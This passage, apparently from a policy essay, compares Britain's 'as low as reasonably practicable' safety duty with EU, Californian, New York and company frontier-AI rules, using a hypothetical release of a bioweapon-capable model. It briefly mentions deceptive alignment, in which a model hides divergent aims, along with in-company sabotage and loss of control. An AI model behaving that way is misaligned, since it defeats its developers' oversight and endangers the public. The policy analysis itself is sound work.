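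In September 2026, the heads of several technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord. It calls for internal controls, a dedicated safety team, an external auditor and an independent board committee, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own policy, but the accord sets no common level of risk for judging the policy itself.

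### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not specify how far the developer must reduce the risks.

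The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Developers can choose whether to sign it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did, while Meta refused and has to show compliance in another way. Under the Code's measures on risk acceptance, a signatory works through these steps:

1. It defines measurable risk tiers, based on capabilities and, if suitable, on estimates of risk.
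2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.
3. It compares the model with them, allowing a safety margin for errors and for safeguards that might fail.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model.

The EU has made risk acceptance an explicit decision, but the developer still chooses the criteria. The Code requires enough safeguards to make the risk acceptable, but imposes no general duty to keep adding them until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction.

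The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Signatories must send it a report on the model, usually by the time of release, and normally also need independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. However, a developer can release a model before the Commission has accepted its report, whereas a British regulator must accept an offshore safety case before operations begin.

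### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must each publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models and apply safeguards. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

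The developer must then follow its framework. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives some voluntary promises legal force. If a company publishes a rule against deploying models above a certain level of risk and then deploys one, the state can sue it. But the company may change the rule if it publishes the revision and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days.

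SB 53 therefore requires a company to keep its own commitments, but not to meet a standard of reasonable care. A developer may find it easier to comply with a vague framework than with a precise one.

New York's legislature came closer to the British approach when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a court could have examined whether the risk was reasonable and not just whether the company had followed its own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

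From 1 January 2027, the New York law will require developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### "As far as possible"

The EU debated a duty to keep reducing risk, but only for "high-risk" AI systems, which have separate rules under the AI Act. These systems include software that screens job applicants or helps decide which emergency patients to treat first. The Commission's 2021 draft would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, and to make sure that the remaining risk was acceptable.

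The phrase already had a history in European medical device rules. An international standard had let manufacturers reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, but its 2012 European edition warned that EU law required them to reduce risks as far as possible, regardless of cost. Manufacturers objected that a designer can almost always add another safeguard.

The legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino made a similar objection to the AI draft and proposed ALARP instead. They argued that "as far as possible" was unworkable and would impose a disproportionate burden, especially if courts read it narrowly, and that it obscured the value judgement in deciding that a risk is acceptable. They preferred a reasonableness test that would let providers weigh costs and benefits openly, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected.

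In 2023, the European Parliament moved partly in their direction with an amendment requiring that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable. The final Act omits "reasonably", and Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development.

On its face, this is stricter than ALARP. Suppose the maker of a patient-sorting system could prevent a very small number of mistakes by running a second model to check the first, at ten times the cost. The check is technically feasible, so the wording seems to require it, but a British duty-holder could refuse it if the cost was grossly disproportionate. Other parts of the article soften the duty by confining it to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate and by referring to an appropriate balance between measures. A court could rely on these passages to take cost into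 account.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027. These rules apply to a frontier developer only if it also provides a high-risk system. A company that builds a recruitment tool on another developer's model has to reduce the tool's risks as far as technically feasible, while the model's developer has the looser duty to mitigate systemic risk.

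### Does the 1974 Act already apply?

Section 3 of the 1974 Act protects people a firm does not employ, and it looks broad enough to cover AI development. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so all three are employers in Britain.

Courts have applied section 3 well beyond factories. In 2007 a jury convicted the office of the Metropolitan Police Commissioner under it over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), the House of Lords held a chemical company responsible for how an independent contractor repaired a tank at its plant, because the repair was part of the company's undertaking. A prosecutor could argue that testing and releasing a model are part of an AI developer's undertaking.

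This argument faces three difficulties. First, in *R v Porter* (2008) the Court of Appeal required a real risk, not a fanciful or hypothetical one, and experts disagree about how real the gravest AI risks are. Second, many of the feared harms would involve a criminal misusing the model, unlike the harm from a badly repaired tank. Third, the Act mainly covers work in Great Britain, so a company that trains and releases a model in California may be outside it even if the model harms people in London.

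Section 6 puts duties on anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an "article for use at work". Designers and manufacturers must carry out any necessary research to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, eliminate or minimise them. Many people want AI developers to do the same, but the Act defines such an article as plant (machinery, equipment or appliances) or a component of it. Software that steers a warehouse robot might count as a component. A chatbot that a company uses over the internet fits the definition poorly, and section 6 concerns people using the article at work, not somebody using it to make a weapon at home.

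Section 3 is therefore the more plausible route, at least for a model developed in Britain. Section 40's reverse burden of proof would then apply too. But no court appears to have tested this argument, and Parliament did not have AI developers in mind.

In its published approach to regulating AI, HSE says it is responsible for AI where its use affects health and safety at work, and for AI in workplace machinery and other products it already oversees. It expects employers to assess these uses and reduce the risks so far as is reasonably practicable, including risks from cyberattacks. This covers a warehouse that uses a robot, and perhaps the robot's maker, but HSE has not claimed a general role in supervising frontier models. Local councils normally enforce health and safety law in ordinary offices, and their inspectors are unlikely to have the expertise to question a developer's safety tests.

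### The duties compared

The table lists the British duty first for comparison. "None stated" means that the company or law sets no general duty to keep reducing risk below its limit.

| Source of the duty | Limit | Duty below the limit | Who must prove what | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 Act, with HSE's framework | Yearly risk of death, as policy | Reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable | Prosecutor proves exposure to risk; employer proves it could not reasonably do more | HSE, ONR, councils and the courts |
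| Seoul commitments | Thresholds each company chooses | None stated | No legal burden | Nobody |
| Anthropic's policy | Capabilities, then a judgement of risks and benefits | "Significant effort" to match some better safeguards | Company makes its own case | Its executives, board and trust |
| OpenAI's framework | Capability tiers and "acceptable" risk | None stated | Company makes its own case | The company; regulators where law applies |
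| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability levels and "acceptable" risk | None stated | Company makes its own case | The company; regulators where law applies |
| EU Act and Code, general-purpose models | Risk acceptable by the developer's criteria | None stated beyond mitigating systemic risks | Developer justifies its decision; Commission must establish a breach | European Commission |
| EU Act, high-risk systems | Remaining risk judged acceptable | Reduce "in as far as technically feasible" | Provider documents compliance; authority must establish a breach | Mainly national authorities |
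| California's SB 53 | Thresholds in the developer's framework | None stated | State must prove a violation | Attorney General |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Thresholds in the developer's framework | None stated | State must prove a violation | Attorney General, with a new oversight office |

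## The duty applied to one AI release decision

In a hypothetical case, a developer in London has finished training a model that could help someone with basic scientific training build a known biological weapon. The model refuses most requests of that kind, and a filter blocks some of the dangerous answers that get through. The engineers say they could build a much stronger filter in three months, but the delay would cost the company £200 million. Assume that section 3 of the 1974 Act covers the release.

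### The duty-holder and the people at risk

The company is the duty-holder because its work creates the risk. It remains responsible even though anyone who built the weapon would be a criminal acting against its wishes. ONR expects duty-holders to assess risks that come from outside their own undertaking if they can act to reduce them. The company can act to reduce the risk from terrorists because it controls who can use the model and which safeguards it has.

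A disease can spread across borders, so almost anyone could be at risk. Individual risk is therefore a poor guide, and the case for delay has to be based on societal risk. Suppose the release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance over the next year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. With a world population of about 8 billion, the average person's risk is about 1 in 800 million, far below HSE's broadly acceptable line of 1 in a million.

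Deliberate misuse also makes the risk harder to estimate. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) warns that an intelligent adversary can make the real risk substantially higher than engineers judged. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Meta claimed its Muse Spark model refuses 98 per cent of bioweapons requests. If each of 50 attempts had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, one answer does not give the attacker a weapon, and the company may close the account. But someone looking for gaps will probably find more of them than average testing would reveal.

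### From no release to full release

Starting with the safest, as ONR prefers, the company's options might be:

1. Never release the model.
2. Retrain it without the most dangerous biological material.
3. Delay the release for three months and finish the stronger filter.
4. Release the model now to vetted customers, and to everyone else when the filter is ready.
5. Release it to everyone now with the existing safeguards.

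Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, work through a similar sequence for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They think the training data is too large for developers to remove all the relevant knowledge. Developers can use human feedback to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this method is imperfect, so they can add another, such as training the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some residual risk will remain, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

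HSE told its major hazard inspectors that duty-holders must adopt every option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable, so the company could not just choose one item from the list. It might have to limit the first release to vetted customers and also remove some biological material from the training data for its next model.

### Looking for good practice

An approved code of practice would carry the most weight, but Britain has none for frontier models. One possible substitute is a 2025 US National Institute of Standards and Technology draft on managing misuse risk, cited in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). HSE can recognise documents from standards bodies as good practice, but a foreign draft would probably not persuade a British court by itself.

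The company would also have to look at its rivals' safeguards. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* reports that Anthropic classifies content in real time and restricts use in high-risk fields, while Google DeepMind emphasises formal thresholds and safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. These are difficult to compare with each other or with Meta's 98 per cent, because real-time classification is a working control, a threshold is a rule for deciding when to add controls, and Meta's figure is a test result.

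Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), inspectors recognise a practice as good only if it takes account of the risk, the cost and technical feasibility, follows the usual preference for engineering over procedures, and has a clear scope. A general promise to apply suitable safeguards could not meet these conditions, but a filter that checks every answer could if its developer disclosed enough detail.

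If one rival already uses the stronger filter, the company can no longer say that the filter is impossible to build, and it will find it harder to claim that the cost is unreasonable. HSE told its major hazard inspectors to expect new technology unless the duty-holder could demonstrate gross disproportion "unequivocally". One rival's use does not by itself make the filter good practice, because the rival may be doing more than the law requires, but each further developer that adopts the filter makes it harder for the others to refuse. The first adopter might welcome this, since its competitors would then have to bear the same cost.

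However, companies that set the practice together may set it low. If the leading developers all agreed that a cheap filter was enough, each could cite the others in its defence. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), Fraser and Bello y Villarino raised a related concern that a vaguely defined "state of the art" in the EU's draft rules would determine how much risk society should bear.

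British practice has two defences against this. First, HSE recognises an industry's own guidance only if the content satisfies it. Second, HSE warns that good practice may not be enough where one event could harm many people, so the duty-holder must ask what else would reduce the risk. In such cases HSE gives sound engineering more weight than arguments about the probability of failure. But both defences depend on a regulator, and no British regulator has that role for frontier models.

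### The cost test

Good practice does not settle the hypothetical case, so the company turns to the calculation. It assumes that an attack would kill 10,000 people and values each death prevented at £2 million, which puts the total harm at £20 billion. The reduction in probability that would justify a £200 million delay depends on the disproportion factor:

- With a factor of 1: £200 million ÷ £20 billion = 0.01, or 1 percentage point
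- With a factor of 10: £200 million ÷ (10 × £20 billion) = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

The company must delay if the stronger filter would cut the probability of an attack by more than this. Suppose it asks three experts, who all agree that the filter would halve the risk over the year the model is in use. Their invented estimates are:

| | Chance of an attack with the existing filter | Reduction from the stronger filter | Value of the reduction | Delay required with a factor of 1? | Delay required with a factor of 10? |
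|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 4% | 2 points | £400 million | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | 0.6% | 0.3 points | £60 million | No | Yes |
| Expert C | 0.04% | 0.02 points | £4 million | No | No |

The highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest, and disagreements this large can easily arise. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) divides building a weapon into steps and multiplies their chances of success. It then accounts for how often people attempt such attacks, using FBI data on mass murder as a rough guide. A ten-step plan has an 11 per cent chance of success if each step has an 80 per cent chance, but only a 0.6 per cent chance if each step has a 60 per cent chance. The paper describes estimating the success of each step accurately as a key challenge.

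Developers more often measure "uplift", meaning how much better people perform relevant tasks with a model's help. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests they do so because they lack reliable estimates of the risk itself. An uplift study can show that a model helps a novice, but not how many novices want to build a weapon.

The company may also prefer Expert C for commercial reasons. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn that companies can exploit uncertainty to produce the low estimates they want. They suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

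The burden of proof would help to decide some of these cases, because in a prosecution the company would have to prove that waiting was not reasonably practicable. If the jury could not choose between Experts B and C, the company would lose. HSE's precautionary approach also favours delay when the evidence is too uncertain to rule out a measure. But the calculation cannot show whether a £200 million precaution was reasonable at first sight, so an inspector would still have to judge that.

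The tolerability bands could make the calculation unnecessary. If a regulator extended HSE's societal risk criterion to 10,000 deaths along the gentler slope, the limit would be 1 in a million a year. Even Expert C's estimate is 400 times that, so the release would be intolerable regardless of the cost of delay. But no regulator has adopted such a limit for AI.

### Lost revenue and delayed benefits

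British practice would let the company count lost profit as a cost. *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016), which the rail regulator ORR wrote for its staff, allowed a railway company to count the revenue it would lose if a safety measure slowed its trains. ORR later withdrew this guidance in favour of advice from the industry's safety body, because it recognised that several sources of guidance could confuse people.

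The company can fairly argue that three months is a long time in this market and that some customers would leave for good. But others would buy the model later, and the company would save the cost of running it in the meantime. ORR also expected a company that relied heavily on lost revenue to show that it could not reduce the loss by rescheduling the work. By analogy, the AI developer would have to consider releasing the model to vetted customers first. If that recovered half the £200 million and added almost no risk, then with a factor of 10 the reduction needed to justify the restriction would fall to 0.05 percentage points.

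The law does not excuse a company from taking a precaution because it cannot afford it. But counting lost profit as a cost of delay has the awkward result that the more a model earns, the more risk the cost test permits. The same is true of a profitable power station, though there the regulator can refuse permission if the risk is intolerable.

The company might also want to count what its users would lose. Suppose scientists and businesses would gain £500 million from three months' earlier access. Adding this would raise the cost of delay to £700 million. With a factor of 10, the filter would then have to cut the probability by 0.35 points instead of 0.1. On Expert B's estimate, the company could then refuse to wait.

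British practice would probably exclude these losses, because they fall on an AI company's users and not on the company itself. ORR did not let railways count passengers' inconvenience or the cost of alternative transport unless the railway itself paid for it, for example in compensation. Training slides from the UK Ministry of Defence (2019) include "the loss of defence capability" among the costs of reducing a risk, but they define the sacrifice as the duty-holder's own, and the ministry itself loses the capability.

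The best argument for including users is that delay can also lead to deaths. If the model would help researchers find a treatment sooner, patients may die while the engineers improve the filter. But companies can easily exaggerate such benefits, and the company's lost revenue already includes what users would have paid for the model. Users may also be able to do much of the same work with older models. A public authority can judge these claims better than a company that profits from accepting them.

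### The rival who will release anyway

The company may argue that delay is pointless because a less careful rival will soon release an equally dangerous model. This argument is partly about how much benefit waiting would bring. Suppose the stronger filter would cut the chance of an attack using the company's own model by 1 percentage point. If 80% of the prevented attacks would happen anyway with the rival's model, the real reduction is 0.2 points, worth £40 million. With a factor of 10, the company would still have to wait. If 95% would happen anyway, the reduction is worth only £10 million and the company could refuse to wait.

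The arithmetic here is sound, because the test concerns how much risk a precaution removes. Koessler and colleagues think limits should usually apply to the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger. But they say it is unclear whether the baseline for measuring that increase should include competitors' systems. If it included systems that competitors are only expected to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

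For example, suppose two companies have equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one without a strong filter. Each company assumes that the other will not wait, so each calculates that its own filter would prevent nothing, and both release immediately. If both had waited, they would have cut the probability of harm by one percentage point, a reduction worth £200 million, at a combined cost of £400 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the law would require a single company that owned both models to wait.

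A British regulator would normally judge each duty-holder by its own undertaking, so the owner of a leaking chemical tank could not excuse the leak by pointing to a neighbour's. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a second leaking tank adds to the danger, whereas an attacker may treat two models as substitutes. A court might therefore accept evidence that an equally dangerous model was already public and could not be recalled. It should be much slower to accept a company's forecast of what a rival will do, especially when the same duty applies to the rival.

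The company could also claim that delay would make the public less safe by giving customers and influence to a careless competitor. The company does not control that harm, so it probably could not count it as part of its sacrifice. A regulator may have more freedom, since ONR can consider risks on another duty-holder's site when it makes its own decisions. An AI regulator with similar powers could examine the evidence and order both companies to wait.

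The company's best reply is that a British regulator could not stop a rival in another country. This serious difficulty may justify an exemption from the regulator in a particular case, but it does not justify letting companies exempt themselves.

### ALARP in AI safety cases

If a regulator demanded a safety case for the release, the company would have to set out all this reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that a safety case should state the safety objectives the system must meet and the conditions under which the case holds. It also says that readers should assume the system is unsafe until the arguments show otherwise. In the paper's example, the developer argues that its model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. The hypothetical company could not argue this, so it would have to show that its safeguards work.

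Their illustrative objective is a chance of less than 1 in 10 million a year that the system will cause an event that kills 1,000 or more people. This happens to match the lower boundary HSE used to screen chemical sites.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which draws on British defence policy, says that a safety case typically has to show that the risk is both tolerable and ALARP. Koessler and colleagues describe bands like HSE's as an option for AI. They also note complaints that ALARP is vague and stifles innovation.

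Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Many AI safety cases focus on whether a finished model passes its tests. Aircraft are safe to fly, they say, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the aircraft did not crash in testing. They want a safety case to begin with the design and continue until the developer retires the system.

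In the hypothetical case, this could have changed the answer. If the company had started work on the filter a year earlier, it might have finished in time and avoided the £200 million delay. If the duty applied only on the day of release, a company could start work on a safety measure too late and then use the cost of delaying the release to justify leaving the measure out.

Their own example is an argument that a frontier system will not lead to a catastrophe. It covers help with weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developer's. For each danger, the developer has to give evidence of controls during development, at release and afterwards. They say a "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the 1974 Act, however, a court could still disagree with that decision.

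### When the possible harm seems unlimited

Feakins and colleagues write that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction or permanent loss of control, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They argue that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer might still release the system if further precautions were grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

This does not work mathematically, because if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability, however small, has infinite value. No finite cost can then be grossly disproportionate, even with a factor of 1. The company would have to adopt every precaution that reduced the probability at all. If withholding the model reduced it, the company could never release the model.

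Using a finite value avoids this but produces figures that nobody can check. Suppose the company values extinction at £2 million for each of 8 billion people, or £16 quadrillion. With a factor of 10, it would have to accept the £200 million delay if doing so cut the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 800 million. No expert can tell whether a filter reduces the risk by that much. The £16 quadrillion also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

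The claim is more defensible if ALARP means the whole British method rather than just the cost comparison. The law requires duty-holders to consider only reasonably foreseeable risks, which excludes purely speculative catastrophes. Inspectors can then ask which precautions are available, what other companies do and why this company should not do more, without putting a price on extinction. These questions can improve a decision even when the severity cannot sensibly be quantified.

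But they cannot show that the remaining risk is low enough. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that ALARP may leave a serious safety gap for new technology, because there may be no practicable way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. ONR accepts that a risk reduced to ALARP can still be unacceptable. If the company in the hypothetical case had tried every reasonable safeguard and the chance of catastrophe was still 1 in 100, the ALARP duty alone would not stop the release.

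## Whether the duty can restrain developers without an agreed risk limit

British employers had a duty to do what was reasonably practicable long before anyone published a general limit on risk. The Coal Mines Act 1911 used the phrase, the Court of Appeal explained it in 1949, and HSE did not publish figures for tolerable risk until 1988. Inspectors and courts could apply the duty in the meantime because they only had to compare a precaution with the risk it would remove. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that numbers still matter less in Britain than elsewhere. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of a reactor failure is below 1 in 10,000 a year, while ONR judges each site's case individually.

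A duty without a numerical risk limit can therefore work in law, provided companies know when they may stop reducing risk. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* recounts that when EU officials insisted that makers of medical devices reduce risks as far as possible regardless of cost, some consultants told their clients to put any economic analysis in a separate document. Under ALARP, a company can do that analysis openly and stop when the cost of the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

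For catastrophic dangers, the British record is weaker evidence that the duty can work without an agreed risk limit. Parliament introduced licences for nuclear sites in 1959, so officials could refuse a dangerous reactor without publishing a numerical limit. In most other industries, ordinary precautions brought the risk far below the limits HSE later set. Nobody knows whether frontier AI is like those industries, and developers may run out of practicable safeguards while the risk is still high.

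### Withholding a model as a safety measure

ALARP is used to compare ways of carrying on an activity, and seldom to decide whether the activity should happen at all. Only the top band of HSE's framework forbids a risk that remains too high after every practicable precaution.

A prosecutor might argue that withholding the model is a practicable safeguard. The developer could reply that section 3 of the 1974 Act governs how an employer conducts its undertaking, and so assumes that the undertaking will continue. This is a good argument against closing the company but a weaker one against withholding a single model, because the company can continue with its others. Fingleton reports that regulators have sometimes relied on the word "trouble" in Asquith's test when judging whether a nuclear plant should keep operating.

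Suppose a court accepted the prosecutor's argument. The sacrifice would then be everything the company expected to earn from the model, say £5 billion. Take the same attack as in the release example, with 10,000 deaths and harm valued at £20 billion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to withhold the model only if the chance of an attack exceeded:

£5 billion ÷ (10 × £20 billion) = 2.5 per cent

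A company could release a model that carried a 2 per cent chance of causing 10,000 deaths. If a regulator extended HSE's criterion for societal risk to that many deaths, the limit would be a chance of 1 in a million a year.

For human extinction, the same formula would require the company to withhold the model if the chance exceeded about 1 in 32 million, but a court could not test a probability that small. A fixed limit therefore makes the clearest difference for very large disasters short of extinction, which the cost test could otherwise permit.

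Not training the model could also be a measure, and it may be the only one that works if the danger is that someone will steal the model or that it will commit sabotage inside the company. It also costs less than withholding a finished model. If training would cost £1 billion, a company that cancels it gives up £4 billion instead of £5 billion, and the 2.5 per cent falls to 2 per cent. But the evidence is poorest before training, because there is no model to test. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers study the possible routes to harm before the final training run, and use earlier models to predict which safeguards the new one will need.

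### A limit in words

A regulator could set a limit without stating a probability. It might forbid the release of any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, unless independent testers have tried and failed to get past the safeguards. HSE took a similar approach when it said it would not license the RBMK reactor, whose design can make a fault worse. Testers could check such a limit by examining what a model does, whereas nobody can observe a yearly chance of catastrophe.

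Developers already set capability thresholds, but they apply them differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that some developers treat a threshold as the point at which to stop, while others treat it as the point at which to add safeguards. Developers also often leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires. A regulator could impose one rule on all developers, but it would still have to decide how reliable the safeguards must be, which involves a judgement about acceptable risk even if nobody expresses it as a number.

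### Licensing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in June 2026 that developers, like nuclear operators, should need a licence before building or releasing frontier systems, according to a summary by AInauten. The main attraction is that a licensing authority can withhold a licence until the developer shows that the model is safe enough, without having to prove that it is dangerous.

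*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies this idea to a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The technical teams would have to present a safety case to the project's board at a series of checkpoints. If they could not, they would have to stop, even if the only reason was that nobody yet knew how to make such a case. Pauses are likely to be necessary, according to the proposal.

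Critics can object that a licence is only a procedure, and that officials still need a basis for refusing one. In the proposal for a centralised project, the board sets thresholds for acceptable risk, so the safety case does not replace a limit. Without any standard, a company refused a licence could fairly complain that the decision was arbitrary, and officials under political pressure might find it hard to refuse anyone. Licensing could also favour the largest developers, which can best afford the paperwork.

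### A test of whether the benefits justify the risk

Radiation protection has a separate test for the question that ALARP leaves out. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, as Fingleton explains, has three principles:

- **Justification:** nobody should adopt a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it does more good than harm.
- **Optimisation:** operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
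- **Limitation:** no individual's dose should exceed the prescribed limit.

British law applies the first principle through a process called regulatory justification. The UK government says this process covers all uses of ionising radiation, and the government plans an early decision on light water reactors as a class.

Under a similar test for AI, a public authority would have to decide whether a model's benefits are worth its dangers. The authority could openly consider gains to users, which a developer probably cannot count under ALARP.

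But a very profitable technology could pass the test while remaining very dangerous. If a model brought £30 billion of benefits and was certain to cause an attack with £20 billion of harm, it would pass, even though the people killed might have gained nothing from the model. Radiation protection guards against this with the third principle, which sets a limit that applies alongside the justification test.

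The benefits are also hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimated an industry's benefits from company revenues, and warn that revenue may not reflect the value of scientific advances. Approving models as a class, as the government plans to do for reactors, would be riskier still, because the next model may have abilities the last one lacked.

### Developers' own thresholds

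Legislators can also hold each developer to the limits in its published framework, as California does. They can do this before agreeing on what risk is acceptable, and a prosecutor only has to prove that the company broke its own rule.

A developer's own rules may contain few requirements definite enough to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. The framework mentioned "appropriate" and "acceptable" levels of risk but left both to the company's discretion, and it had no criteria for accepting the risk that a model's own aims go wrong.

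Many developers also judge a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges that this can cause "risk creep". Suppose a company may release any model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. Ten such releases could add two points without anyone breaking the rule. Fixing the baseline at a particular date would prevent this, but the Forum fears that it would put careful developers at a disadvantage if others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

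Relying on a developer's own limits is therefore the weakest of the four substitutes, though it would be stronger if the developer needed a regulator's permission to relax them. Licensing combined with a limit stated in words is the most promising, because a regulator can apply it before anyone has agreed on a probability.

### Koessler's case for numbers

Koessler and colleagues think a numerical limit is the more principled tool, because it concerns the harm itself. It would also let a regulator hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, and commit a company to an acceptable level of risk before the company had a result to defend. But they consider present estimates too unreliable to decide a release. They would use the limit mainly to choose capability thresholds, in roughly these steps:

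1. A regulator or company sets a limit, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that a model enables an attack with 1,000 deaths. (This figure is invented.)
2. Analysts work out how such an attack could happen, and estimate its likelihood for models of different abilities.
3. They identify the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. The developer tests its models for that ability and adds the safeguards when a model reaches it.

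The developer then relies on test results, which are less uncertain than estimates of catastrophe. But the uncertainty has moved to the second step, and if the analysts are wrong by a factor of ten, the developer will be testing for the wrong ability. Koessler and colleagues accept this and say that the limit should inform the choice of threshold without determining it. The method still lets the analysts do the uncertain part early, with help from outside experts, instead of in the week before a launch.

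### Proposals that name a figure

Campos and colleagues go further, proposing that a developer choose a maximum risk and then set pairs of measurable thresholds. The first threshold in each pair is a level of model ability, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, and the second is how well the safeguards must work once the model reaches that level. If the safeguards fall short, the developer must pause development.

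They give one illustrative figure. The table compares it with Russell's figure for extinction, reported in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), and with two existing limits that Koessler and colleagues cite from a survey of other industries.

| Source of the figure | Harm | Highest yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | A language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | 10 per cent |
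| British limit for transporting dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 |
| Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion |
| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The British and Swiss limits differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same number of deaths. Regulators therefore cannot copy a figure from another industry without first choosing which industry and which country.

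The 10 per cent figure looks high even for an illustration. If five developers each had a model at that limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack on infrastructure would be about 41 per cent a year. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk society will accept from AI systems, so a regulator would have to divide it among developers.

Russell takes a 1 in 10 million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown as acceptable and makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter. This adjustment is modest, because extinction would kill millions of times as many people as even a very bad meltdown. He also says that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The article quotes technology executives' estimates of between 10 and 25 per cent, but these are for catastrophic harm more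 broadly and are given without a time period, so they do not directly support his claim.

A limit must also specify which harms it covers. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers tend to accept or reject each danger separately, with little guidance on how to combine them. A model might pass separate tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and still be too dangerous overall. American rocket regulators had this problem when they set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three.

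Despite these difficulties, a numerical limit can settle a case when experts disagree, as long as their estimates all fall on the same side of it. It would have done so for the three experts in the release example.

Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the limit, as do Koessler and colleagues. At an AI summit, Russell asked governments to decide on an acceptable level for each type of consequence, NDTV reported. Even the Frontier Model Forum says that the final decision needs public debate. The obstacle is mainly that no government has set a limit, rather than that developers insist on setting it themselves.

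### Do existing frameworks imply unreasonable confidence?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, object to going ahead without numbers. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviews five companies' safety frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025.

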